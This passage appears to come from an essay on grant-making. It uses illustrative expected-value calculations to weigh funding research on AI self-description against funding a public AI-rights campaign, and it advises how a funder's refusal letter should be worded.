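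| Cost of delay | The team may break up, and companies are making decisions now | Low unless a lasting legal change is close |
| Explaining a refusal | Easy, and useful to other donors | Easy, but the funder must make clear that it isn't rejecting research |

Suppose each proposal would do three times as much good per dollar as the donor's next best grant. The research is then worth an extra $600,000 and the campaign an extra $6 million. If refusing either one now would destroy 20 percent of that extra value, refusal would cost $120,000 for the research and $1.2 million for the campaign.

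The difference comes from the expected loss. Few people will read a technical paper on how models describe themselves, so the donor might put the chance of a damaging scandal at 1 percent and the damage at $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000, which is less than $120,000, so the donor should make the grant. An advertising campaign is meant to reach millions of people. If it has a 10 percent chance of doing $30 million of damage, perhaps by turning a legislature against every group that works on AI, the expected loss is $3 million. That is more than $1.2 million, so the donor should refuse.

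The donor may be right to refuse the campaign even if they think it is a good use of money. The numbers are invented, though, and the decision on the research would change if the chance of a scandal were above 2.4 percent, which is hard to tell apart from 1 percent. A donor who is unsure could ask the team not to announce early results on television, or share the grant with another funder. If the researchers planned to promote the project by claiming that a popular chatbot was suffering, much of the proposal would be a campaign, and the donor should judge it as one.

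With the same expected loss, the campaign becomes worth funding if delay would destroy more than half of its value. An ordinary law against AI personhood probably doesn't meet that standard, because a later legislature can repeal it. An amendment to a state constitution might, since voters would usually have to approve any reversal. Even then, the donor should ask whether advertisements for AI rights would help defeat the amendment or help its supporters raise money. A quieter effort to keep the question open, with lawyers and scientists explaining what nobody yet knows, might protect most of the same value with less risk.

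If the donor refuses the campaign, they should explain in the letter that they object to a public campaign at this stage but still welcome research proposals. They should also state what would make them reconsider, such as a measure of AI experience that scientists who disagree about consciousness would accept, and give a date for reviewing the decision. The applicants can then show the letter to another donor, who can decide whether they share the first donor's concern.
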